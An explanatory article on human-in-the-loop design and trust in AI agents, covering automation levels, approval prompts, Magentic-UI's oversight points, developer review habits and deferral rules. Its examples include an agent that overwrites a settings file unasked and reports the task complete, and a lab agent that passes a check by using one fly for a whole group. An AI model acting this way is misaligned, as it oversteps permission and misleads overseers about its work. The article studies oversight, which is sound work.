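# Human-in-the-loop system design and people's trust in automated agents

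## What do "human in the loop" and "trust in an agent" mean?

A human-in-the-loop system is an automated system in which some or all actions take effect only after a person has decided on them. Engineers, arms-control lawyers, doctors and software companies all use the phrase, but not always in the same sense. Discussions of these systems often involve trust, because a person who supervises a machine has to decide how much to rely on it. Both terms have more exact meanings in the research literature than in everyday speech.

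A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to read, write and run software on a developer's computer. A developer might ask one to tidy up an old project. The agent finds files that seem to be unused and prepares a command to delete forty of them. A box then appears showing the command, with one button to allow it and one to refuse, and the agent waits until the developer presses one.

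This scene illustrates most of the basic terms. An agent is an automated system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal, such as a driving system or a coding program. The developer is the overseer, the person whose job is to approve, watch, correct or stop the agent. The box with the two buttons is an approval prompt. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, observe that such prompts blur the line between user and overseer, since the same developer wants the job finished and is also supposed to stop it from going wrong. The risks they list for such systems include silently edited or deleted files, leaked data and unauthorised payments.

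### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

The usual division into three arrangements is clearest in Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which calls for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It sorts robotic weapons by how much humans are involved. A weapon with a human in the loop can select targets and use force only on a person's command. With a human on the loop, the weapon does both by itself, while an operator oversees it and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it does both without any human input.

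The coding agent can work in any of the three ways. The approval prompt puts the developer in the loop. If the agent instead runs its commands while the developer watches, ready to stop it, the developer is on the loop. If it works overnight and the developer finds the result in the morning, the developer is out of the loop.

With a person in the loop, the agent waits until that person responds, whereas with a person on the loop it continues unless the person intervenes, so it may delete files while nobody is watching. The three labels fit single actions better than whole products, because an agent may mix them in one session. For example, it may read files freely, edit them while the developer watches, and ask before it deletes anything.

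All three labels describe who formally has the say, which may differ from who has control in practice. Human Rights Watch counts some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because the supervision is so limited that the human might as well be absent. It cites Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favours such weapons, as saying that oversight would not be effective if the operator were merely a rubber stamp. Similarly, a developer who presses "allow" forty times a day without reading the prompts is formally in the loop, but the agent can act about as freely as it could with no prompts.

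### Three lineages of one phrase

The confusion around "human in the loop" is partly historical. Mitchell and colleagues define it broadly, as an approach in which people take an active part in a system's operation by giving feedback, validating output, making decisions or labelling data. They trace the phrase's present use to three lineages that have merged.

In aviation, the human in the loop must prevent unintended harm. A pilot, for example, monitors an automated aircraft and takes the controls when something goes wrong. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the human must authorise consequential actions, such as firing a weapon. In machine learning, people provide training data by labelling examples or reacting to a model's outputs, and developers use this data to train the model further.

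A developer at an approval prompt may be all three at once. The developer looks out for damage and gives permission, and the company behind the agent may later use the record of allowed and refused commands for training. But the jobs differ a good deal in what a mistake costs. A careless label is one bad example among thousands, whereas a careless approval deletes the files. The shared phrase also leaves room for a misleading claim, since a company could truthfully say that it had humans in the loop when it trained a system that nobody can now stop. What follows concerns people who supervise an agent's decisions, and leaves aside people who label training data. (Mitchell and colleagues go on to argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", which is a claim about evidence and needs evidence to settle it.)

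### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Whether the developer presses "allow" depends partly on trust. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation where the person faces uncertainty and is vulnerable. *Trust Us*, a later analysis of the concept, describes their paper as one of the two that researchers cite most often for a definition.

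Under this definition, trust requires uncertainty and vulnerability. If the developer knew exactly what the command would do, there would be no need for trust. If a complete backup sat on another disk, the developer would hardly be vulnerable. Trust is also relative to a person's goals, so someone can trust an agent to reformat code but not to delete any. Lee and See's "agent" may be a machine or another person who acts on one's behalf. Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring Trust From Users’ Behaviours*, adopted the definition partly because it treats human and automated teammates alike.

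Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is the behaviour of following or depending on an agent. Lee and See borrow a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs give rise to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to behaviour, so far as circumstances allow. Trust therefore doesn't always lead to reliance. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still work by hand, because there is no time to switch it on or because switching it on is more trouble than it saves. Conversely, a developer who has a low opinion of an agent may press "allow" because reading forty file names would take too long. A log of approvals therefore records reliance, and nobody can tell from the log alone what the developer thinks of the agent.

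Some researchers define trust as an intention, one step beyond an attitude. In 1995 Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined it as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do a particular thing, whether or not one can monitor or control it. Lee and See themselves called this the most widely used definition of their day. *Trust Us* describes the intention as the result of weighing the attitude against perceived risk. For example, the developer might let the agent work freely on a hobby project but not on the company's billing code, while holding the same opinion of the agent in both cases. The developer's trust would then differ between the two projects under the 1995 definition, but not under Lee and See's.

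Lee and See had a practical reason for distinguishing trust from behaviour. Behaviour also depends on workload, a person's confidence in their own skill and their grasp of the situation. Researchers who call the behaviour itself "trust" cannot separate the effect of trust from the effects of these other factors.

Trustworthiness is how well the agent actually performs and keeps to its user's purposes. It is a property of the agent, whereas trust is an attitude of the person. Lee and See write mostly of the automation's "true capabilities", which is a slightly narrower idea because a very capable agent could still pursue something its user never asked for. Their model does include purpose among the things on which people base their trust.

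### Calibrated trust, misuse and disuse

Trust is calibrated when it matches the agent's trustworthiness. Lee and See plot trust against the automation's capability, with good calibration along the diagonal. The area above the diagonal is overtrust, where a person trusts the system more than its capabilities justify, and the area below is distrust, where the person trusts it less than they justify. More trust is therefore not always better. People should have low trust in an untrustworthy agent, and a designer who raises that trust makes things worse.

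They add two refinements, resolution and functional specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A developer's trust has poor resolution if they feel much the same about an agent that fails every third task and one that fails every hundredth. Functional specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to particular functions or modes of a system. A developer whose trust has high functional specificity might trust the agent to write tests but watch it closely whenever it accesses a database.

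Calibration is a relation between a person and a system, so assessing it requires looking at both. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (Rehman, 2026) states that a direct assessment requires independent evidence of how the system performs, and that people may be wrong when they judge that they trust a system about the right amount. Heavy reliance is not enough to show that trust is well calibrated, since a person may rely heavily on a system because it is good or because they overestimate it.

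In 1997, before Lee and See published their definition of trust, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished the misuse of automation from its disuse, now the standard names for failures of reliance. Misuse means overreliance, although in writing about AI the word often means use by criminals. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation that would have helped. Lee and See give an example of each. When the automated navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected the automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

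Parasuraman and Riley used a third term, abuse, for automating a function without due regard for the people who will have to work with it. Designers and managers who do this leave the operator with whatever tasks the machine does not do. People quote this term less often than misuse and disuse, but it deserves more attention because the other two blame the operator, and Parasuraman and Riley held that abuse can promote both.

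In a single decision, overreliance means following the agent when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Both can be identified only in hindsight. Someone who always follows an agent that is right 99 times in 100 will also follow it the one time it is wrong. That counts as overreliance in that decision, but always following the agent may still be a sensible policy if checking every time would be a greater burden than the occasional mistake.

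### Errors of omission and commission

A person who relies too much on an agent can go wrong by acting or by failing to act. An error of commission is following a wrong suggestion. For example, the agent proposes to delete a folder that it describes as temporary files, and the developer presses "allow", but the folder holds the only copy of last year's data. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, the agent overwrites a settings file during a task without asking for permission, then reports that the task is complete. The developer sees no warning and does not check. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* made an error of omission.

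*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of empirical studies, links both errors to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion instead of checking the evidence oneself. Complacency, a related term, means reduced monitoring of a system that has usually worked. Researchers had typically treated the two separately, but the review aimed to explain them together.

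An approval prompt gives the overseer a chance to avoid an error of commission by refusing a wrong suggestion. It does very little to prevent errors of omission, because it appears only where somebody has arranged beforehand for the agent to stop, and nobody had arranged a stop before the settings file was overwritten.

### What the person is there to do

So far the overseer has been there to catch mistakes, but there are often other reasons, and people who demand a human in the loop seldom say which they have in mind. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) criticize policymakers for this in *Humans in the Loop*, a study of how law treats these arrangements, and ask, "what do we want humans in a loop to do?" They identify nine possible roles, including correcting errors, slowing a process down and preserving jobs. One person often fills several.

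Four purposes matter most for someone who supervises an agent. One is catching errors, which includes stopping the whole system in an emergency. Another is supplying context and preferences that the agent lacks. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. This assumption is reasonable for most patients but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions. The software can work correctly and still lack this information, but a doctor who knows the patient can adjust for it.

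The person may also be there to give consent. The forty files belong to the developer or the developer's employer, and even an agent that was never wrong about which files were obsolete would have no right to delete them without permission. This purpose is closest to the weapons lineage, in which a person must authorise the act. Finally, the person may be there to take responsibility for the outcome. Crootof and colleagues note that this role often falls to the same person who checks for errors, since a supervisor is the last one able to affect the result.

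A design can serve one of these purposes and fail another. When an approval prompt shows a long command in a notation the developer cannot read, approving it creates a record of who to blame. But the developer has little chance of spotting an error in the command and can hardly have given informed consent. An automatic backup before every deletion limits the damage from mistakes, but does not require anyone's permission.

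Crootof and colleagues recount a case in which the gap between the purposes did much more harm. In August 2017 the US Navy destroyer *John McCain* collided with another vessel, and ten sailors died. The ship's new navigation system had proved error-prone, so the captain ran it in manual mode. He did not know that this removed several safeguards and let helmsmen transfer the steering between stations without realising it. The display showed which station had control, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed it was the wrong one. The people on the bridge had little chance of catching that error in time. The Navy nevertheless found the captain at fault and charged him with homicide.

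## Where in an agent's work can a person decide?

To reach a goal, an agent gathers information, makes sense of it, chooses an action and carries it out, usually many times over. A person can intervene at any of these steps, before the agent starts or after it finishes. Decades ago, engineers developed much of the vocabulary for describing where people intervene, for machines such as underwater robots.

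### Ten levels of automation

The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. It has ten levels, running from a person who does everything to a computer that does everything. In the version that later researchers usually quote, they are roughly as follows:

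1. The computer gives no help, and the person makes every decision and takes every action.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then goes ahead.
7. It acts by itself, then always informs the person.
8. It acts by itself and informs the person only if asked.
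9. It acts by itself and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

An approval prompt is level 5, with the person in the loop. Level 6 looks similar, but the person is on the loop because the agent proceeds unless they object.

From level 7 upwards, the person learns of an action only after it has happened, if at all. Some agents that appear to ask permission belong at these levels. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a 2026 review of what such agents can do, points out that if an agent has already done something irreversible before it asks, the person is being notified and has no control.

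A single automation level describes many systems poorly. For example, an agent asked to buy museum tickets might search the web without asking anyone, recommend one ticket, and wait for permission to pay. Searching here belongs near the top of the scale, and paying belongs at level 5.

### A level for each stage

In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed rating each part of a system's work separately. Their paper, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, splits the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage has its own level of automation. An agent that buys museum tickets might have high automation for finding museums and comparing prices, but low automation for choosing a ticket and paying for it.

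They meant the model to give designers an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far. They argued that designers need one because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and can burden the operator with new coordination work.

The model also shows that an approval prompt may cover only a small part of the agent's work. A user who must approve the payment controls the last stage. But if the agent searched only resellers' websites, the user is approving the best of a poor set of options, and the prompt might not show that the museum sells the same ticket for less.

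### Does more automation make failures worse?

If automation leaves people with little to do, they may be slow to take over when it fails. One proposed remedy was to automate tasks only partially. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved and so preserve their situation awareness, which is their understanding of what is happening in a system, what it means and what is likely to happen next.

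Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues compared systems by degree of automation in *Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation* (2014), a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. The degree rises when automation reaches a higher level within a stage or extends to a later stage. A higher degree clearly improved routine performance and, to a lesser extent, reduced workload. When the automation failed, however, people who had worked with more of it tended to perform worse and have poorer situation awareness. This harm seemed most likely when the automation went beyond analysing information to choosing the action. One plausible reason is that people can confirm a choice without the understanding of the situation they would need to make it themselves.

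Jamieson and Skraaning looked for the same trade-off among licensed operators in a realistic nuclear power plant simulator and did not find it (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020). They doubt that results from simpler laboratory tasks apply to trained professionals doing complex work. This is a serious objection to using the meta-analysis as a design rule, although professional crews are scarce, and a study with few of them can miss a real effect.

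Neither result transfers directly to someone supervising a coding agent, who may be as experienced as a reactor operator but seldom has rehearsed procedures to follow when the agent fails. The boundary that Onnasch and colleagues identified does carry over, because agents built on language models are well past it. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe users of these agents as delegating discretion, the judgement about how to do a task, along with the task itself.

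### Five places to step in

Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research prototype, lets people step in at five points in an agent's work. The system can browse the web, write and run code, and handle files. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Magentic-UI* and offer it to other researchers for studying how people and agents work together. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) illustrate some of its features with a user buying tickets to local museums. Suppose this user wants two tickets for Saturday.

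Before the agent starts, the user can limit what it can do. Magentic-UI has an allow-list of websites, and the agent needs permission to visit any other. The agent's browser and code also run in containers, separate from the rest of the computer, so it does not have the logins saved in the user's own browser. The user sees only settings at this stage and has to guess what might go wrong. Someone who has overpaid a reseller before might allow only the museum's own website. That prevents the same mistake, but the agent can still choose Sunday by mistake on the museum's website.

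The user can next decide during joint planning, when the agent drafts a list of steps in plain English and does not begin until the user accepts it. The user can rewrite the steps, ask for a different plan, or answer the agent's questions if the request was unclear. It is easy to tell the agent at this stage to use the museum's official site, because it has not yet spent any money or much time. When Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 people use the system, many edited the plan, usually to add personal preferences, but the agent did not always follow the changes.

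But plans leave a lot out. On three of the four benchmarks the team used, the median plan had only two steps. An agent with the step "Select two tickets for Saturday" in its plan may still click on Sunday. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* notes that approving a high-level plan gives the user no way to catch a low-level error. The user may also approve a plan that cannot work because it rests on a false assumption, such as that the museum opens on Saturdays. If the agent discovers the problem and needs a new plan, Magentic-UI asks the user to approve that too, but the agent may not notice the problem.

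The user can also approve single actions, through a feature called the action guard. Its developers sorted types of action into three classes. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the agent must ask. Scrolling never is, so the agent goes ahead. Clicking a button may or may not be, since one button opens a calendar and another pays for the tickets, and here a separate language model judges whether the user needs to approve. (Where to draw this line is a large design problem in itself.)

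When the agent is about to pay, the user sees the proposed action and can allow or refuse it. The user can still correct the wrong date at this point if they think to check the basket. Several participants in the study wanted prompts for payments, but half of them thought a prompt for adding something to a basket was unnecessary. Four asked for a third option besides yes and no, which makes sense because a user who sees the wrong date wants to change it, and refusing the payment doesn't change it. The guard doesn't protect against actions that it wrongly lets through. For example, if the agent has already submitted the user's email address in a reseller's form, refusing the payment won't get the address back.

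A single approval can also cover very different amounts of work. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that one text command may combine many small steps, so each mistake has larger consequences. Approving a command that runs a whole program is a much bigger decision than approving a single click on "Sunday", even if the two prompts look identical.

Live monitoring lets the user watch the agent and step in while it works. Magentic-UI shows the agent's browser live, with an animated preview of each action. The user can pause the agent, take over the browser, make a correction such as changing Sunday to Saturday, and hand control back. The agent can also hand control to the user, for instance when it meets a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out.

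Monitoring requires somebody to watch the agent. In the team's tests, the agent's steps typically came about five seconds apart, and a successful run on one set of web tasks took a median of 114 seconds. A user who watches the whole run might as well do the task themselves. One participant said that constant watching "defeats the whole purpose", and several wanted to leave the agent running while they did something else. But if they look away just as the agent submits a wrong order, they won't catch the mistake in time.

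Finally, the user can review the work afterwards. Magentic-UI gives an answer along with a record of the agent's steps and screenshots, and the user can ask follow-up questions. The user can now see the wrong date, but the agent has already paid. The user can tell the agent to try again or ask the museum for a refund.

The records can also be hard to read. Passi and Singh cite a test of Magentic-One, which the team later adapted into Magentic-UI. Its five component agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. A user who spots a problem may also let it pass. One participant in the Magentic-UI study noticed the agent taking aquarium prices from an unofficial site, remarked that this rather defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway.

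Mozannar and colleagues also tried to measure how much a person's help improves the system's results. They gave the system 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of general tasks for AI assistants, and had a second language model play the user. Working alone, the system completed 30.3% of the tasks. With a simulated user that could see a human-written solution plan, it completed 51.9%, although it asked for help in only 10% of tasks.

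The team calls results of this kind a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real users can interrupt whenever they like. That seems too generous, since real users seldom have a worked solution in front of them, and the simulated user supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks. The experiment suggests that a little information at the right moment can help a lot, but it is weak evidence about what an ordinary person would contribute.

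### What developers do in practice

People may not use all five of the places where they can step in. In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who used coding agents at work. They identified four forms of oversight: control in advance, joint planning, live monitoring and review afterwards. They did not list approving single actions as a separate form.

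Developers varied most in how much they set up beforehand. Some maintained long files of instructions, or lists of things the agent must never delete, while others kept the default settings. One developer used an agent that another team had configured and did not know who had chosen the underlying model. When planning, developers broke large jobs into pieces they could test separately. Some wrote the few crucial lines of code themselves when the agent repeatedly failed to do what they wanted.

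The developers rarely watched the agent work, which Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect was because the tasks were small and finished quickly. Some treated an unusually long run as a sign of trouble. The Magentic-UI tests give this habit some support, since the median failed run took 237 seconds, about twice as long as the median successful one. One developer found that correcting an agent mid-task did not work even with the right information, and that it was better to stop it and start again.

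Most of the discussion was about reviewing the agent's work afterwards. A developer working on part of a larger system read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on knowing exactly how the code worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration. Asking an agent to fix one thing made reviewing more tiresome, because it might change others, and the developer then had to read everything again.

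Developers had so much to read that they took shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, and they skimmed summaries and file names for anything odd. They tended to trust the agent when they didn't know a programming language or code library, although that was when they were least able to tell if it was wrong. One developer ran two different agents on the same request and felt more confident if they agreed.

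They also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. A test runs code on a chosen case and checks the result, so it can reveal only the errors its author thought to look for. For example, a program that calculates museum prices might pass ten tests and still charge for a two-year-old if nobody wrote a test with a small child in it. The risk grows when the agent also writes the tests, since it may overlook the same case in both the code and the tests.

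*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment in which this sort of checking failed. The 36 participants would have looked diligent, since they tested the code and reviewed the results, but their checks did not produce the evidence they needed to reveal a hidden fault. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success in finding defects varied considerably.

Dhanorkar and colleagues defend the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, and they have a point, because nobody can read everything a fast agent produces. One developer made the best case for relying on tests, arguing that nobody needs to look at the code at all if people take full responsibility for the tests and the tests capture everything the designer wanted. People would then make their decisions about the tests instead of the code. That may be a good exchange, but it depends on the tests being complete, which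 is hard to establish, and on somebody reading them as carefully as they would have read the code.

The sample limits how far these findings generalise. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. Most had generous computing budgets, and the tasks they handed over were fairly small, so the study gives little guidance on agents that work alone for hours. The study also relies on what people said they did. The division into before, during and after came partly from the interview questions, which covered each stage in turn.

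*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), another interview study of people who work in software, reports some of the same behaviour. How closely participants oversaw an agent depended on the risk, the complexity of the task, their trust in the agent and how much time they had. Several skipped the agent's displayed reasoning because there was too much of it.

### Right answers from the wrong method

The error in the museum example is at least visible on the ticket. Passi and Singh describe harder cases from a computational biology laboratory, where a team of biologists and computer scientists tests coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on ordinary research tasks.

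One task used video of fruit flies near a small light that switched on and off. The agent was supposed to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average the results across the group. Its final figures fell within the permitted margin, so it passed. When the researchers reviewed its work, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The same method would have given a wrong answer with a less typical fly, and the researchers could not have discovered this by checking only the output.

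Another task was to label whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air at each moment of its walk. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them carelessly can shift every label by one video frame. The program still runs without errors, and the graph looks plausible. The lead researcher used a few quick visual checks, such as whether the left and right legs alternated, as they should in a walking fly. Such checks can catch gross mistakes, but the legs would still alternate after a shift of one frame.

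Passi and Singh present this as an example of real-time monitoring, but the team examined outputs and logs after each run rather than watching the agents continuously. The case is therefore better evidence about which signs a reviewer should look for than about live supervision.

The team also debated how much to tell the agent at the start. A minimal prompt gave it the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal one added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made code. The project's supervisor worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" to the agent, so that its success would prove little. Ordinary users face a related problem. Spelling out every detail takes away much of the benefit of delegating, but the agent has to make its own assumption about any detail they omit. In one small experiment the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the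 maximal prompt cost more to run.

Passi and Singh conclude that people can intervene effectively only if they know enough about an agent, can see enough of what it does and have enough control over it. In the systems they observed, builders mostly provided ways to intervene, and sometimes ways to control the agent, but neglected the knowledge and visibility users need to judge when to act. Adding a pause button is easier than explaining what an agent has been doing. The argument is persuasive, but the laboratory study and the developer interviews are not fully independent evidence for it, because Passi worked on both.

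### Comparing ways to oversee an agent

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*. In their study, 48 participants oversaw agents in a live web environment under four strategies, which differed in how person and agent divided the work and how closely the person was involved. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but people's success at intervening once a problematic action was visible did not improve as much. Participants did not rate any one strategy best on every measure.

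Planning and intervention therefore seem to serve different purposes. In the ticket example, a good plan may keep the agent off a reseller's website without helping the user notice any sooner that the agent has clicked "Sunday". The qualitative findings suggest that people also need to recognise when a risky moment calls for their judgement. Giving them more controls does not ensure that they will.

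*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) proposes making such moments easier to recognise by organising the display around the user's "mandate", meaning their expectations for how the agent should do the task. For the museum trip, the mandate might be two tickets for Saturday, from the official site, for no more than £40. The interface would show how the agent's current behaviour relates to these terms, and the user would decide on changes to them instead of approving every action. The paper recommends this design but does not test it. The design would spare the user many clicks, but an agent that had misread the date could still report that it was keeping to the mandate.

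## When should an agent ask a person, and when should it act alone?

An agent wastes its user's time if it asks about everything, but if it never asks, it will eventually do damage that a question would have prevented. Designers therefore need a rule for deferral, which means handing a decision to a person. Engineers worked out the basic mathematics for machines that recognised patterns, such as printed characters, long before coding agents existed.

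### Chow's rule

Suppose a machine sorts letters by reading handwritten postcodes, and can pass any letter to a clerk. A misread postcode sends the letter to the wrong town, which costs a dollar, and the clerk costs ten cents a letter. If the machine estimates a 95% chance that its reading is right, the expected loss from using that reading is five cents, which is less than the clerk costs. The break-even point is 90%, so at 80%, where the expected loss is 20 cents, the clerk should read the letter.

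This is an instance of Chow's rule. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) works out which cases a machine should reject to get the best trade-off between errors and rejections. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) states the general form of the rule, which is that the machine should abstain when the expected loss from its best answer exceeds the loss from abstaining.

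It can be hard to weigh errors against requests for help, for instance when the errors are missed tumours and each request takes up a radiologist's time. A hospital could instead set the error rate it will accept and let the machine handle as many scans as possible within that limit. Or it could set the share of scans the machine must handle and keep errors as low as possible. Franc and colleagues proved that all these approaches lead to the same kind of strategy, ranking cases by expected loss and passing those above a cut-off to a person. So a team that cannot weigh errors against requests, but knows that its reviewers can read thirty cases a day, can still choose a threshold.

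Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every abstention. That is roughly right for the clerk in the sorting office, but an agent's user may be busy with something else when the agent asks, and may also give a wrong answer.

### The cost of an interruption

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) treats asking a question as one of an agent's possible actions, with its own benefits and drawbacks. Its example is LookOut, a program that reads a user's email and estimates the probability that the user wants to schedule something. LookOut can do nothing, ask the user, or fill in an appointment. Each option has one value if the user wants the appointment and another if not. The program weights the two values by their probabilities and picks the option with the highest expected value.

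Suppose, using invented numbers, that making an appointment is worth 1 if the user wants it and 0 if they don't. Doing nothing is worth 1 if the user doesn't want the appointment and 0.5 if they do, since they can still make it by hand. Asking is a small nuisance, so it is worth 0.9 either way. The program should then do nothing when the probability that the user wants the appointment is below 20%, act when it is above 90%, and ask in between.

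If the user is busy, asking might be worth only 0.8. The program should then stay silent if it is less than 40% sure the user wants the action and act if it is at least 80% sure, so it asks in a much narrower range of cases. But as Horvitz notes, an unwanted action also does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which pushes the threshold for acting back up. The harm in his example was only an unneeded calendar window. An agent about to erase files would need to be almost certain that the user wanted this before acting without asking.

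LookOut had other ways to avoid a bad guess. It waited before offering help, and waited longer after long messages because users took longer to read them. When it could not identify a specific time, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. Similarly, a coding agent can do less by moving a file to the trash instead of erasing it.

### Learning where the person is weak

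*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) addresses the other problem, that people make mistakes too. It gives the example of a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but is unreliable when the melanoma has no pigment. With a fixed penalty for abstaining, the model would pass such cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. *Predict Responsibly* therefore replaces the fixed penalty with the loss expected from this person on this case, a method called learning to defer. Chow's approach is the special case in which the person's expected loss never varies.

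*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows that in the simplest case, where all mistakes are equally bad and asking has no downside, a model should defer exactly when the person is at least as likely to be right. A model with a 70% chance of being right should therefore keep a case if the person has a 60% chance, but a model with a 95% chance should defer if the person has a 98% chance. When asking does have a downside, the person's advantage must be large enough to make up for it.

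Madras and colleagues tested the idea with simulated people. In one test, the system predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend. The simulated person had information that the model lacked, but the researchers added random errors to the person's judgements of younger defendants. These errors made the person less accurate overall than the model, yet the best combination of the two beat either alone. The system had learned to defer to the person more often on older defendants, where the person was reliable.

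Mozannar and Sontag used labels that real people had given to small photographs. The average annotator was right 95.2% of the time overall, 91.0% for cats and 97.8% for horses. The combined human-AI system was right 96.3% of the time, only about one percentage point better than the person alone, but the person had to label only about half the pictures.

Both methods need a record of the person's decisions and the correct answers. The photograph dataset had fifty people's labels for every picture. A coding agent may have a single user, and its log of approvals does not show which approvals were correct. The people in these experiments also decided from scratch, whereas an approval prompt shows the user an action the agent has already chosen. The relevant measure for an approval prompt is therefore how likely the user is to catch a harmful proposal.

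### A worked example

A simple rule puts these pieces together. Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, d the chance that the overseer catches it if asked, L the loss if nobody does, and c the cost of asking. The agent should ask when

p × d × L > c

The left side is the loss that the question can be expected to prevent. Suppose the loss is 5,000 dollars and a prompt costs one dollar of the developer's time. With an overseer who catches 90% of harmful actions, asking pays when the chance of harm is above about 1 in 4,500. If d is 0.136, the threshold rises to about 1 in 680, and if d is 0.05, to 1 in 250. (The two lower values come from an experiment with 1,053 testers in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and are the overall catch rate and the approximate rate after 50 or more prompts.)

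Asking inattentive people less often can make sense because their review may cost more than the harm it prevents. If an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $5,000 of harm, the expected loss is $5. Asking a person with a d of 0.05 costs $1 and reduces that loss by only 25 cents. Reducing the other $4.75 takes something else, such as a backup or tighter limits on what the agent can do.

The example leaves out harmless actions that the overseer wrongly refuses. If people refuse 2% of harmless actions and each refusal wastes 50 dollars of work, each prompt costs about a dollar more on average, which roughly doubles the thresholds. The example also counts only the errors a prompt catches as its benefit, leaving out the value of a person's consent.

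The rule also treats each prompt separately, although people may pay less attention as prompts accumulate. If they do, an overseer who is asked less often can catch more harmful actions. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a session. Twenty are risky, each with a 1 in 100 chance of harm, and the other 180 are routine, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance. Over 1,000 sessions, the agent would take about 218 harmful actions. Suppose also that the overseer catches 17% of the harmful actions among the first 50 prompts of a session and 5% after that. These rates simplify the pattern in the same experiment.

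If the agent asks about everything and the risky actions are spread evenly, the overseer catches about 17 of the 218 harmful actions. If it asks only about the risky ones, the overseer never gets past the twentieth prompt and catches 34. At a dollar a prompt, the first policy costs $200,000 and prevents about $87,000 of losses, while the second costs $20,000 and prevents $170,000. The one-dollar figure doesn't include the effect of each prompt on the attention left for later ones. Even the better policy misses 184 harmful actions, and it works only if somebody can tell in advance which actions are risky.

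### Where the rule breaks down

An agent's own estimate of p may be badly wrong. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the machine's probabilities contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different categories. An agent might, for example, use a lower threshold for deletions than for edits.

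Agents can greatly overestimate their chance of success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), agents estimated this chance before, during and after a task. Some that succeeded 22% of the time predicted 77%. Estimates made beforehand tended to distinguish successes from failures better than those made after reviewing the finished work, although the difference was not always significant. Telling agents to look for bugs produced the best-calibrated estimates.

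Agents often don't notice that they need to ask. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or muddled several pieces of necessary information in each of a set of programming and database tasks. One task was to count "quick" pit stops in motor races, with no definition of quick. The agents could ask a simulated colleague who knew the answers. Four leading models of early 2026 solved 75–89% of the tasks within three attempts when given full information, but 4–24% when they had to decide whether to ask. Many agents filled the gaps with confident assumptions instead of asking.

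The researchers chose tasks that agents could almost never solve without asking, so the size of the drop does not show how common such gaps are in ordinary work. The drop does show that access to a person is of little use to an agent that doesn't recognise when it needs help. An agent also can't ask all its questions at the planning stage. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model to ask better questions, and the improvement carried over between programming and database work.

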